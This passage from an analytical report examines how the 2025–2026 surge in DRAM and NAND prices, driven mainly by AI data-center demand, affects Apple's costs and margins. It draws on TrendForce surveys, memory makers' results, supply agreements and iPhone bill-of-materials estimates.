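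Memory is not the only cause of the forecast decline, but its effect could still be larger than the total decline. This happened in the June quarter, when savings elsewhere offset part of memory's effect. Cailian Press's summary of the November call lists similar savings, along with Apple's price rises, and describes memory as the main pressure on the margin.

### Why the full cost is larger

Gross margin reflects higher memory costs only after Apple's efforts to offset them. Suppose that, at current prices, memory adds $6 billion to the cost of the devices sold in a quarter. If older stock saves $1 billion, other parts become $0.5 billion cheaper, and higher device prices bring in $2.5 billion, gross profit falls by only $2 billion, a third of the increase in memory costs. Apple has mentioned each of these offsets, but the amounts here are invented.

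Some of the savings on other parts may come from Apple's own designs. Kevan Parekh said in January that the company's investments in its own processors and modems were helping gross margin. Apple might have made these savings even without a memory shortage, and its margin would then have risen. A loss measured against the March margin doesn't include that missed increase.

Price rises did almost nothing to protect Apple's margin in the June quarter. Tsai's post on the higher Mac and iPad prices is dated June 25, two days before the quarter ended. Tom's Hardware credited the increases, the refunds and the older stock with protecting the margin, but the refunds and older stock accounted for nearly all of the effect. In the September quarter, the new prices applied throughout, and The Wall Street Journal credited price increases with much of Apple's revenue growth, according to Michael Parekh.

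Part of the $2.7 billion shortfall in the September quarter may not be lost profit, because a price rise that only covers the extra cost of memory still lowers the percentage margin. Cook told analysts in July that Apple weighs units, revenue and margin together, and does not use a formula to protect either its percentage margin or its profit in dollars.

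## What surveys of memory prices show

Market researchers track memory prices directly, while Apple's accounts reflect them only through their effect on its margin. In the most widely quoted series, the contract price of standard DRAM in the third calendar quarter of 2026 was about five times its level a year earlier. The rise slowed after June but had not stopped by December.

### How the surveys work

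Most of the percentages in news coverage come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research company that also runs the price service DRAMeXchange. It sells monthly contract prices and quarterly forecasts to subscribers and publishes the main findings in free press releases. Counterpoint and TechInsights sell similar research.

TrendForce calls its source a survey, but in its press releases it does not name the companies that respond or say how many there are. It appears to survey both buyers and sellers. Its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), for example, covers both how much more phone makers can afford to pay and how memory makers divide up their capacity. Both groups have a reason to slant their answers during negotiations, since sellers gain when the market expects a large price increase and buyers when it expects resistance.

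Each quarterly percentage is the change in the average contract price from the quarter before. The main series, which TrendForce calls "conventional DRAM", covers memory for PCs, servers, phones, graphics cards and consumer electronics, but not HBM. The low-power DRAM in iPhones, iPads and recent Macs is only one part of this average, and TrendForce also reports on it separately.

### How the forecasts changed

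In September 2025, TrendForce still expected prices to fall in the first half of 2026, though by less than it had previously forecast (*DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2025).

TrendForce first forecast that DRAM contract prices would rise 8% to 13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. At the end of October, with contracts still under negotiation, its *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18% to 23%. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) put the forecast at 45% to 50% a month later, which matched the actual rise.

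TrendForce revised its forecast for the next quarter by even more. On January 5, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) forecast that prices would rise from the previous quarter by 55% to 60% for standard DRAM and 33% to 38% for NAND flash. Four weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised those forecasts to 90% to 95% for DRAM and 55% to 60% for NAND.

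Memory price forecasts can change considerably after a quarter has begun because many buyers have not yet agreed on a price. In January 2026, cloud companies were still negotiating their annual agreements, and TrendForce expected little progress with Chinese phone makers until late February. A forecast made during the quarter therefore combines prices already agreed with guesses about the rest.

In early July, memory makers were signaling price increases of around 30%, according to Li's *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (2026), published in the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. TrendForce forecast a third-quarter increase of 13% to 18% for standard DRAM and had not changed that range by October. Sellers do not always get the increases they ask for, and several American cloud companies had signed long-term supply agreements that restricted them, according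 to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).

### The record from mid-2025 to December 2026

All the percentages below are TrendForce's, and each is a change from the previous quarter.

| Calendar quarter | Standard DRAM | Low-power DRAM for phones | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | Rose (outcome) | — | — |
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% (outcome) | — | — |
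| January–March 2026 | +90–95% (forecast, February) | About +90% (forecast, February) | +55–60% (forecast, February) |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% (forecast, March) | Up to +83%, high-end phones (forecast, June) | +70–75% (forecast, March) |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% (outcome, estimated in October) | +8–13% (forecast) | +10–15% (forecast, July) |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% (forecast, December) | Smaller rise than in the previous quarter (forecast, October) | +15–20% (forecast, October) |

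The April–June forecasts for standard DRAM and NAND flash come from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). The Wall Street Journal and iClarified's *Apple's Buying Power Weakens as AI Memory Crunch Drives Up Costs* (2026) reported the figure for high-end phones. TrendForce first expected third-quarter phone DRAM prices to rise by less than 10%, then raised its forecast to 8–13% in *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, which described negotiations as a stalemate.

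Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives the October estimates. It lists the third-quarter figure for NAND flash as "18~13%", probably a misprint for 13% to 18%, which would be above the July forecast. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce repeated its fourth-quarter forecast for standard DRAM at a Seoul event on November 18. The forecast appeared again on December 1 in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

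A second set of figures attributed to TrendForce is much higher. *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, gives rises of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2026. It describes TrendForce as citing other reports, so the figures probably don't come from TrendForce's own survey.

DRAM revenue offers a rough check on the price surveys, because revenue is price multiplied by volume. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reported a 59.5% rise in the second quarter. Revenue rose another 24.5% in the third. If prices for all DRAM had risen 80% and then 40%, memory makers would have had to ship about 11% less each quarter than in the quarter before. HBM, whose price rose more slowly in the third quarter, could account for some of the gap between those price increases and revenue growth.

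TrendForce's estimate that prices rose 13% to 18% in the third quarter looks a little low. For revenue to grow 24.5% at those prices, shipments would have had to grow by roughly 6% to 10% in three months, but Counterpoint puts their growth over the whole year at only about 4%.

### How the increases compound

Each percentage applies to a price that earlier increases have already raised. The example below starts with $10 worth of standard DRAM in the third quarter of 2025 and uses the midpoint of each TrendForce range.

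| Calendar quarter | Rise | Price | Added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | | $10.00 | |
| October–December 2025 | 47.5% | $14.75 | $4.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 92.5% | $28.39 | $13.64 |
| April–June 2026 | 60.5% | $45.57 | $17.18 |
| July–September 2026 | 15.5% | $52.64 | $7.07 |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | 12.5% | $59.22 | $6.58 |

The four increases up to September 2026 add up to 216%, but they compound to a 426% rise in price. The largest increase in dollars came in the second quarter of 2026, although the percentage increase was smaller than in the first. Even the 12.5% increase forecast for the end of 2026 would add more dollars than the 47.5% rise a year earlier. Apple's costs can therefore keep rising while price growth slows.

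The low and high ends of the ranges put prices in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.9 to 5.6 times their level a year earlier. Counterpoint's data give a similar result. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue grew 369% over the same year while shipments grew about 4%, which makes the average price 4.5 times as high. Counterpoint's total appears to include HBM, so the two measures should not match exactly.

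The other two columns start later. Phone DRAM cost up to 3.9 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as at the end of 2025, if high-end chips rose by the full 83% in the spring. NAND flash would cost between 3.3 and 3.9 times as much at the end of 2026 as a year earlier.

### Contract and spot prices

Spot prices usually move before contract prices, so the gap between them can indicate where contract prices are heading. When the spot price is well above the contract price, a memory maker could earn more on the open market and has little reason to renew a contract at a low price. Buyers can hold out for a reduction when the spot price is below the contract price. In 2018, DRAM spot prices fell for months before contract prices turned down in the fourth quarter. In 2021, spot prices began to fall in the spring, and contract prices followed in the autumn.

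That signal is harder to interpret in 2026. Nearly half of DRAM is now sold under long-term agreements with price ceilings, according to Evertiq's December report on TrendForce's figures. A spot price above the contract price could just mean that the ceilings are holding contract prices down, not that a large contract increase will follow.

A weak open market is also a less reliable sign of falling contract prices than it used to be. Companies that make memory cards and USB drives were buying little in July 2026 because they could not pass their costs on to shoppers, and they were still cautious in October. Yet TrendForce forecast that rising demand from data centers would push up NAND contract prices in both quarters.

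### Why Apple's prices may differ

Apple's contracts are confidential. An industry average cannot show Apple's volume discount, or any rebate or advance payment that changes the real cost of an order.

The price a company pays also depends on when it settles its contract. TrendForce reported in February that most American phone brands had started settling their first-quarter contracts in late 2025, well before their Chinese competitors. Apple is by far the largest American phone brand, so it may have settled some prices before the worst of the January surge. That would fit the small effect on margins that Cook described in January.

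Micron's average DRAM price rose only about 17% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while standard DRAM prices rose 45% to 50%. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* attributes this to Micron having negotiated earlier than Samsung and SK Hynix. TechInsights' *Memory Pricing Report April 2026* (2026) also reports that buyers' prices vary considerably with the timing and structure of their contracts.

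Averages also combine customers whose prices are changing at very different rates. If half of all purchases were under a price ceiling and their prices did not rise, an average increase of 12.5% would mean that prices for the other half rose by 25%. For NAND flash, the fourth-quarter average includes data center drives, the only kind of memory whose price growth TrendForce expected to accelerate, while phone makers were mostly using storage chips they already had.

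Older DRAM stock protected phone makers from rising prices for a while, as it did Apple. By the third quarter of 2026, buyers of phone DRAM held an average of 12 to 14 weeks' worth. In *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, 蘇 (2026) reports TrendForce's finding that phone makers had run out of low-priced stock by the fourth quarter.

Prices also don't show whether buyers can get enough memory. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported that shortages were worsening in late October even as price growth slowed, and that industry sources expected the leading makers to supply 30% to 50% less for two or three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation that shipments would grow in the fourth quarter, but a company that believed Han's report would have good reason to order early, whatever the price.

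### Apple's weaker bargaining position

*三星电子与苹果即将签署DRAM半导体长期供货协议* (东方财富网, 2026) describes how Apple used to buy memory on short contracts and ask for a lower price at each renewal. It could do this because of its size. Apple is probably the world's largest buyer of NAND flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *AI infrastructure surge begins squeezing Apple's component costs*. By early 2026, however, it was competing with AI companies willing to sign contracts lasting several years and pay in advance. Nvidia alone was buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of DRAM.

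In September, Apple reportedly accepted sharply higher memory prices from Samsung for early 2027 (Li, 2026, *Apple reportedly accepts Samsung's 1Q27 memory hike*). Two months later, the two companies were close to a DRAM agreement that would last four to five years from the first half of 2027, according to MacRumors' *Apple Close to Rare Long-Term Memory Deal With Samsung* (2026). Apple would commit to a minimum volume, and the price would depend on market conditions at the time.

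Such a deal would protect Apple from running out of memory but not from paying more for it. Many cloud companies have price ceilings in their agreements, but the reported terms give Apple none. 신 (2026) notes in *애플도 '메모리 줄서기'···삼성·SK, 공급자 우위 굳힌다* that long-term contracts can also set a minimum price. AppleInsider's *Chip shortage forces Apple to sign long-term contract with Samsung* (2026) called the terms unusually favorable to Samsung. Apple had until then been the only major technology company without a long-term DRAM agreement with Samsung, according to 东方财富网's *业内惊呼“活久见” ！苹果和三星电子或达成长期DRAM供应协议* (2026), and it had recently signed one with SK Hynix on terms that favored the supplier.

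The November reports on Samsung appeared within two days of each other and probably draw on one article in South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, so their agreement adds little confirmation. Everything reported since January suggests that Apple is paying closer to the market price, but none of it shows how large Apple's discount used to be or how much of it remains.

Like the due dates of Apple's purchase obligations, the surveys are evidence against higher prices as the sole cause of the $33 billion rise. If memory made up $12 billion of the June total, as assumed earlier, TrendForce's combined increases of 24% to 36% for the third and fourth quarters would add $3 billion to $4 billion. If Apple had also been paying three-quarters of the market price in June and lost the whole discount over the summer, the total addition would be about $9 billion.

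Higher memory prices could explain the full $33 billion only if Apple had been paying about a third of the market price in June. That is hard to believe, because its chief executive had just said the company was paying significantly more for memory.

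## Evidence that AI data centers caused the shortage

Demand from AI data centers was the main cause of the memory shortage, and the chipmakers' results fit that explanation better than any other. Data centers account for a growing share of sales, and memory makers are putting new capacity into products for them. Other causes made the price rise worse. The industry had invested too little after its last slump, worried buyers stockpiled, and only three large companies make DRAM.

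### How AI servers take memory from phones

AI servers use large amounts of ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, and they store training data and AI models on drives built from NAND flash. Some also use low-power DRAM, the type in iPhones. 杨 (2026) reports in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* that SK Hynix plans to sell more of it in a server module called SOCAMM. Apple therefore competes with AI companies for some of the same chips and for the factories that make them.

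HBM puts extra pressure on those factories because each gigabyte uses more of a wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which chips are made. In 2024 Micron estimated that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers. The vertical connections between layers take up room on every chip, and one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack.

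Suppose a wafer yields 2,400 gigabytes of phone DRAM (an invented figure), and a memory maker moves 10,000 wafers a month from phone memory to HBM. The three-to-one ratio comes from Micron.

| | Used for phone memory | Used for HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Memory produced | 24 million gigabytes | 8 million gigabytes |
| Devices supplied | 2 million phones with 12 gigabytes each | About 27,800 AI processors with 288 gigabytes each |

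Each AI processor uses wafer capacity that could have supplied memory for 72 phones. The factory is as busy as before, but it produces 16 million fewer gigabytes of memory a month.

A modest loss of supply can raise prices sharply because phone makers have no substitute for memory. Suppose the 10,000 wafers were a tenth of all those used for ordinary DRAM, and that buyers cut their purchases by only 1% for each 10% rise in price. Reducing demand by a tenth would take about ten such rises in a row, which would make the price 2.6 times as high.

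New factories cannot quickly make up the difference, because each takes two to three years to build and bring into production. *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn't dodge the memory chip* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Deutsche Bank analysts who said memory production was becoming "a zero-sum game". SK Hynix warned on October 28 that more factories would not necessarily mean more supply. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that HBM and other advanced products take more resources to make, and that finer manufacturing processes no longer increase output as much as they used to.

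### What the memory makers reported

All three large DRAM makers reported record results in the autumn of 2026. The operating margin in the table is the percentage of revenue left as profit after research and other running costs.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | July–September | July–September | June–August |
| Date of results | October 29 | October 28 | September 30 |
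| Revenue | 140.7 trillion won (memory only) | 104.6 trillion won | $54.2 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 427% | 328% | 379% |
| Operating margin | 72% (all chips) | 80% | 81% |

The Samsung figures come from 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*, and the SK Hynix figures from Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. SK Hynix's operating profit of $62.8 billion exceeded Apple's gross margin of $54.8 billion, even though gross margin doesn't subtract running costs.

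Record profits alone do not show who caused the shortage, because higher prices raise revenue from every customer. A breakdown of sales by customer is more useful, and *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) gives one for Micron.

| Micron business unit | Revenue, June–August 2026 | Share of total | Multiple of a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core data center | $18.0 billion | 33% | 11.4 |
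| Cloud memory | $16.3 billion | 30% | 3.6 |
| Mobile and client (phones and PCs) | $13.1 billion | 24% | 3.8, with the unit below |
| Automotive and embedded | $6.8 billion | 13% | 3.8, with the unit above |

Micron's two data center units brought in 63% of its revenue, up from about 54% a year earlier. Revenue from phone, PC and car makers nearly quadrupled, but their share of the total fell.

Micron sells HBM through its cloud memory unit, whose revenue grew no faster than sales to phone, PC and car makers. The core data center unit, which sells ordinary server memory and data center drives, grew far faster and added about $16.4 billion in revenue, more than any other unit. Over the past year, then, the pressure on prices came at least as much from AI companies buying ordinary memory as from HBM taking up wafers. Data center sales overstate AI demand somewhat, because a server running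 a payroll database uses the same DDR5 as one supporting AI processors.

Micron also expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027 and bring HBM's profitability closer to that of ordinary DRAM, which means ordinary DRAM has been more profitable. A memory maker interested only in this quarter's profit would move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, but Micron has already signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM.

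Micron's shipments are the most direct evidence that memory is moving away from consumer devices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, Micron's client business was its only unit to ship less memory in one quarter of 2026, even though consumer memory earned an 88% margin. If demand had risen everywhere, Micron would have had little reason to ship less to such profitable customers. Some of them may have bought less because of the price, but this would also have freed memory for data centers.

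Samsung makes both memory and phones, so its results show how the shortage affects both sellers and buyers of memory. Its chip division earned 106.5 trillion won, about $80 billion. Its phone and network business lost 0.6 trillion won, even though it belongs to the world's largest memory maker. Expensive memory is probably not the only reason for that loss.

The timing also suggests that AI was the cause. Micron's combined revenue from HBM, high-capacity server modules and low-power server DRAM grew more than fivefold to $10 billion in the fiscal year that ended in August 2025, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). By late October 2025, SK Hynix had described its HBM, other DRAM and NAND flash as "virtually sold out" through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). Both came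 before the steepest rises in contract prices, in the first half of 2026.

### Unmet demand and new capacity

In October 2026 SK Hynix told analysts that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its long-term agreements and the orders under negotiation would take up nearly all of its DRAM and HBM capacity through 2029. Samsung expects AI demand to far exceed the industry's supply in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). In June Micron blamed the shortage on AI-driven demand and limits on supply, according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*. By the end of September it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

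All of these companies gain from the impression that demand will stay strong. It supports their share prices and encourages customers to sign long contracts. What they do with their factories is better evidence, because it costs them money:

- SK Hynix plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and use it for more HBM4, the newest generation of HBM. It also plans to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026.
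- Samsung plans to raise the share of HBM, server DRAM and server drives in its sales in the December quarter.
- Micron is investing in entirely new factory sites, according to Futurum's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026).

Much of the increase in memory output will go to data centers. Apple would benefit only indirectly, if the new supply satisfied AI buyers and they stopped bidding for the rest of the memory supply.

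### How long-term supply agreements work

By the end of October, SK Hynix had signed long-term supply agreements with 14 major customers, including the world's main cloud companies. The agreements usually run for five years, and together they cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Buyer and seller agree on a price range, and the buyer pays a deposit so that its purchase plans turn into real orders.

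These terms split the risk between buyer and seller. In a hypothetical contract, a cloud company agrees to buy 100 million gigabytes a year for five years at the market price, but never below $8 or above $15 a gigabyte, and pays a $1 billion deposit.

- If the market price rises to $20, the cloud company pays $15 and saves $500 million that year.
- If the market price falls to $5, it pays $8, which is $300 million more than it would pay on the open market.
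- If it no longer needs the memory, it can lose its deposit. Some supply contracts go further and charge the customer for goods it never collects.

The price floor and the deposit also reduce the memory maker's risk in building a factory, since it has some assurance of income if the market collapses.

By late June, Micron had signed 16 such contracts, which it calls Strategic Customer Agreements, and Shilov put their value at $100 billion. According to Fortune (2026), four were with the largest cloud companies and nine with smaller automotive suppliers. That leaves three for medium-sized technology companies. The automotive agreements show that some buyers sign because they fear running out, whether or not they work on AI.

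The $100 billion in contracts, spread over several years, would cover only a modest part of Micron's revenue, which was $133.2 billion in fiscal 2026 alone. Like Apple's $33 billion, it is a promise of future purchases, and Micron will count it as revenue only as it delivers the memory.

These agreements make shortages worse for companies that haven't signed. Suppose a memory maker has promised half its output to contract customers, and a production problem cuts total output by 10%. If the contract customers still receive everything they ordered, everyone else gets 20% less. This helps explain why Apple, after years of short contracts, signed with SK Hynix and began negotiating with Samsung on terms that favored the sellers.

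### Nvidia's commitments compared with Apple's

Nvidia, which designs most of the processors in AI data centers, is one of the largest buyers of HBM. Its supply commitments reached $390 billion in late October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's November 17 filing. In the spring, they were $119 billion.

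Nvidia and Apple had almost the same revenue in their latest quarters, which makes the difference in their commitments easy to see.

| | Apple | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | September 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
| Revenue | $114.5 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Gross margin | 47.9% | 74.8% |
| Commitments to suppliers | $89.7 billion (manufacturing) | $390 billion |
| Rise in the quarter | $32.7 billion | $111 billion |

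Apple's manufacturing obligations would cover about five months of its product costs. Nvidia's commitments would cover more than three years of its cost of sales at the latest quarter's rate, though it would use the supplies much faster because its sales have been doubling every year. The two companies may not count exactly the same things, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Nvidia's total supply commitments rose by $160 billion in the second quarter of fiscal 2027, from $119 billion to $279 billion. Memory is only part of that total, but some coverage repeated the mistake of Apple's "manufacturing bill" headline. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported in August that Nvidia had committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, including a supply pact with SK Hynix. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* more carefully describes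 the increase as "mainly tied to memory".

Two larger figures are also easy to misread. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments come to $540 billion if they include promises to customers as well as suppliers. *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* (Tom's Hardware) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that supply and capacity commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter. Nvidia's reported supply commitments rose by $160 billion and then $111 billion, so SemiAnalysis must have counted something else as well.

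### Why AI buyers can pay more

Apple can afford to pay as much for memory as an AI company, but higher memory prices take a larger share of its profit on each device. If an AI processor sells for $40,000 with 288 gigabytes of HBM and a phone sells for $1,000 with 12 gigabytes of DRAM, a $10-per-gigabyte increase in both memory prices would add $2,880 to the cost of the processor, or 7.2% of its selling price, and $120 to the cost of the phone, or 12% of its selling price.

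| | AI processor | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Extra memory cost | $2,880 | $120 |
| Extra cost as a share of the selling price | 7% | 12% |
| Gross profit before the rise | $30,000 (75%) | $480 (48%) |
| Share of gross profit lost if the selling price stays the same | 10% | 25% |

Nvidia can also pass on higher memory costs more easily than Apple, whose customers can keep their old phones for another year. Futurum reported in August that memory costs had raised AI server prices by more than 15% for some customers, yet Nvidia's revenue grew 20% in the following quarter. Its customers are cloud companies hurrying to open data centers, and a delay may cost them more than expensive memory.

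Higher memory prices still affect AI companies. Nvidia forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, down about three to four points. Shilov links rising costs to Nvidia's new pricing strategy for its next fiscal year. According to CIO Dive, Nvidia expects memory to stay scarce until the end of that year, in January 2028, and attributes the shortage to the same surge in demand that is driving its own sales. Nvidia often emphasizes strong demand, but here it was also acknowledging a cost problem.

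### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Memory makers lost billions of dollars when demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic. Micron cut wafer production by about 20% in November 2022, SK Hynix more than halved its investment plans for 2023, and Samsung announced a production cut in April 2023. A factory that a company chose not to start in 2023 could have opened in 2025 or 2026, just as the shortage began.

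Those decisions help explain why supply could not respond, but they are a poor explanation for the surge itself. If the cuts had been enough to cause it, prices should have jumped when output was lowest, in 2023 and 2024. Prices recovered from the slump, but DRAM contract prices were falling again by the end of 2024. As late as September 2025, TrendForce expected lower prices in early 2026. The industry had roughly enough capacity for the demand forecasters expected, but actual demand was much higher.

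### Stockpiling

Buyers who fear a shortage can create one by stockpiling. If buyers who normally hold eight weeks of memory build up to 13 weeks over six months, their orders during that time will be about 19% larger, even though they are making no more phones or servers. TrendForce found that phone makers had 12 to 14 weeks of DRAM in stock by the third quarter of 2026, and Apple was holding far more components than a year before. Stockpiling must therefore have added to demand.

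The shortage may also inflate suppliers' demand figures. Customers who expect to receive half of what they request have a reason to request twice as much, so SK Hynix's claim that HBM demand is more than double its supply probably overstates how much customers would use. Deposits discourage inflated orders, but only from customers who have signed contracts.

AI companies can stockpile too. Tom's Hardware argued that Nvidia's huge commitments effectively keep rivals from getting enough manufacturing capacity. It also reported that Jensen Huang had apparently begun to doubt the strategy was sustainable before he left as chief executive. To the extent that Nvidia orders supplies to keep them from competitors, its commitments overstate how much memory data centers need.

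Stockpiling, unlike real use, should eventually lead to lower prices, because buyers with full warehouses order less than they use. By the fourth quarter of 2026, phone makers had used up their cheap memory and were mostly drawing on NAND flash they already had, but prices were still rising because data centers kept buying.

Some AI companies have also been considering redesigning their products to use HBM stacks of eight memory chips instead of 12. SK Hynix explained this as a way to build more AI systems from the same limited supply. A company buying mainly to stockpile memory would not need to change its designs, which suggests that demand for HBM, at least, comes largely from systems that customers want to build now.

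### The power of three suppliers

SK Hynix's accounts show that higher production costs were not the main reason for the price rise. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its revenue grew by about 80 trillion won and its costs by about 8 trillion, so about 90% of the extra revenue became operating profit. Its operating margin was already 47% in the third quarter of 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*.

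Profits this high could mean that the three suppliers are holding back production to keep prices up. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and agreed to pay fines of $300 million and $185 million. Micron cooperated with the investigation and avoided a fine.

A later case shows how hard it is to prove coordination. In 2018, American buyers accused the same three companies of agreeing to limit supply during the price rise of 2016 and 2017. The companies denied it, saying each had made its own business decisions. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one of these lawsuits in 2022 because the companies' similar behavior was just as consistent with each acting alone. With so few sellers in the market, each can see that a rush to expand would lower its own prices, so each has reason to expand cautiously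 even without a secret agreement.

SK Hynix is filling its M15X factory as fast as it can, and all three companies could sell more memory at very high margins. This is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, that they are deliberately holding back production, because doing so should leave idle production lines or postponed factories. However, they could still be expanding more slowly than they would with more competitors.

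Production figures also don't show whether manufacturers deliberately restrained output or shifted it to HBM. Either could explain the slow growth in DRAM shipments, which Counterpoint estimated at 4% a year. For example, if better manufacturing raised output per wafer by 11% while a tenth of all wafers moved from ordinary DRAM to HBM, total output would grow by about 4%. To tell the two explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how many wafers each company could have processed, how many it did process, and how many of those became HBM.

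## Estimates of the memory cost in each device

The most detailed public estimate is that the memory in a 256GB iPhone 18 Pro costs about $144 more than the memory in its predecessor. Other estimates of the increase range from almost $60 for the base model to nearly $300 for the largest Pro Max, although the higher figure includes parts other than memory. Apple has not confirmed any of these estimates. Most of them, multiplied by the number of iPhones Apple sells, give a total far larger than the fall in its profit margin would suggest.

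### How analysts estimate a bill of materials

Once a phone is on sale, analysts buy one, take it apart and identify the components. They price each part using market surveys or a model of what it costs to make, then add up the prices. TechInsights' *Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max Teardown*, for example, puts that phone's bill of materials about 3% above that of Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra.

For an unreleased phone, analysts apply forecast prices to the expected parts list. Bai (2026), an analyst at Counterpoint, used a cost model to estimate the cost of the iPhone 18 Pro Max in July, two months before its release. TrendForce's report *iPhone 18* (2026), dated September 2, also gives a projected cost.

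A teardown shows how much memory a phone has and often who made it. TechInsights' *The Apple iPhone Unveiled* lists 8GB of DRAM and 256GB of SK Hynix NAND flash in the iPhone 17e. But a teardown doesn't show what Apple paid for the memory, so even estimates based on one have to assume a price.

A bill of materials also leaves out much of what determines Apple's profit:

- Apple's discounts, rebates and advance payments are confidential.
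- Some estimates include assembly and testing, and others cover only the parts.
- Shipping, warranty repairs and patent licenses add to Apple's cost of sales but are not parts.
- Development is in neither the bill of materials nor cost of sales.
- Analysts usually apply current prices, although Apple may have bought the chips months earlier for less.

The discounts and older stock make Apple's real costs lower than the estimates. According to Newsquawk's *Apple's (AAPL) iPhone 18 Pro 256 GB BOM cost*, outside estimates have often been too high for this reason. The error may be smaller now that Apple has less bargaining power.

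### The published estimates

The widely quoted figures for the iPhone 18 all date from before the Pro models went on sale. TechInsights has since taken apart a Pro Max and scheduled a webinar for October 14 that would cover the phone's cost, but its public summary of the teardown gives no dollar figures.

TrendForce's *iPhone 18 Pro BOM Cost Expected to Surge Nearly 40%* (2026), published on August 10, forecast the 38% increase for the 256GB iPhone 18 Pro. The headline of MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Costing Apple 38% More to Make, TrendForce Estimates* (2026) made the forecast sound like a cost Apple was already paying.

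The figure of almost $60 is older and covers a different phone, the base iPhone 18, which Apple is holding back until 2027. Tom's Hardware attributes it to analysts cited by The Wall Street Journal early in 2026, without naming them.

MacRumors' *iPhone Memory Costs Set to Quadruple by 2027* (2026) traces the Financial Times figures of 10% and 45% to an analysis by the bank JPMorgan.

TechInsights published the most complete set of prices. *iPhone 18 Pro’s Price Hike Estimate From A Research Firm* (Sohail, 2026) reports the firm's June estimate that 12GB of DRAM had risen from $39 to $145 and 256GB of NAND flash from $13 to $51. Gotechtor gives the totals as $582 for the iPhone 17 Pro and $726 for the iPhone 18 Pro. Everything except memory accounts for about $530 of each total.

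In July, Counterpoint's Bai put the increase for a Pro Max with 1TB of storage at nearly $300. Counterpoint Research's *Chipflation* (2026) repeated that figure in August and added a range of $200 to $250 for models with 256GB or 512GB.

| Originator | Date (2026) | Device | DRAM and NAND flash | Assumed memory cost | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts cited by The Wall Street Journal | Early in the year | Base iPhone 18 | Not given | Not given | Almost $60 more for memory |
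| JPMorgan | April | iPhones in general | Not given | Not given | Memory's share up from about 10% to as much as 45% by 2027 |
| TechInsights | June | iPhone 18 Pro | 12GB and 256GB | $145 and $51 | Total cost up $144, or 25% |
| Counterpoint | July | iPhone 18 Pro Max | 12GB and 1TB | NAND flash over $250 | Total cost up nearly $300 |
| TrendForce | August | iPhone 18 Pro | 256GB of NAND flash; DRAM not given | Not given | Total cost up 38%; memory's share 34% |
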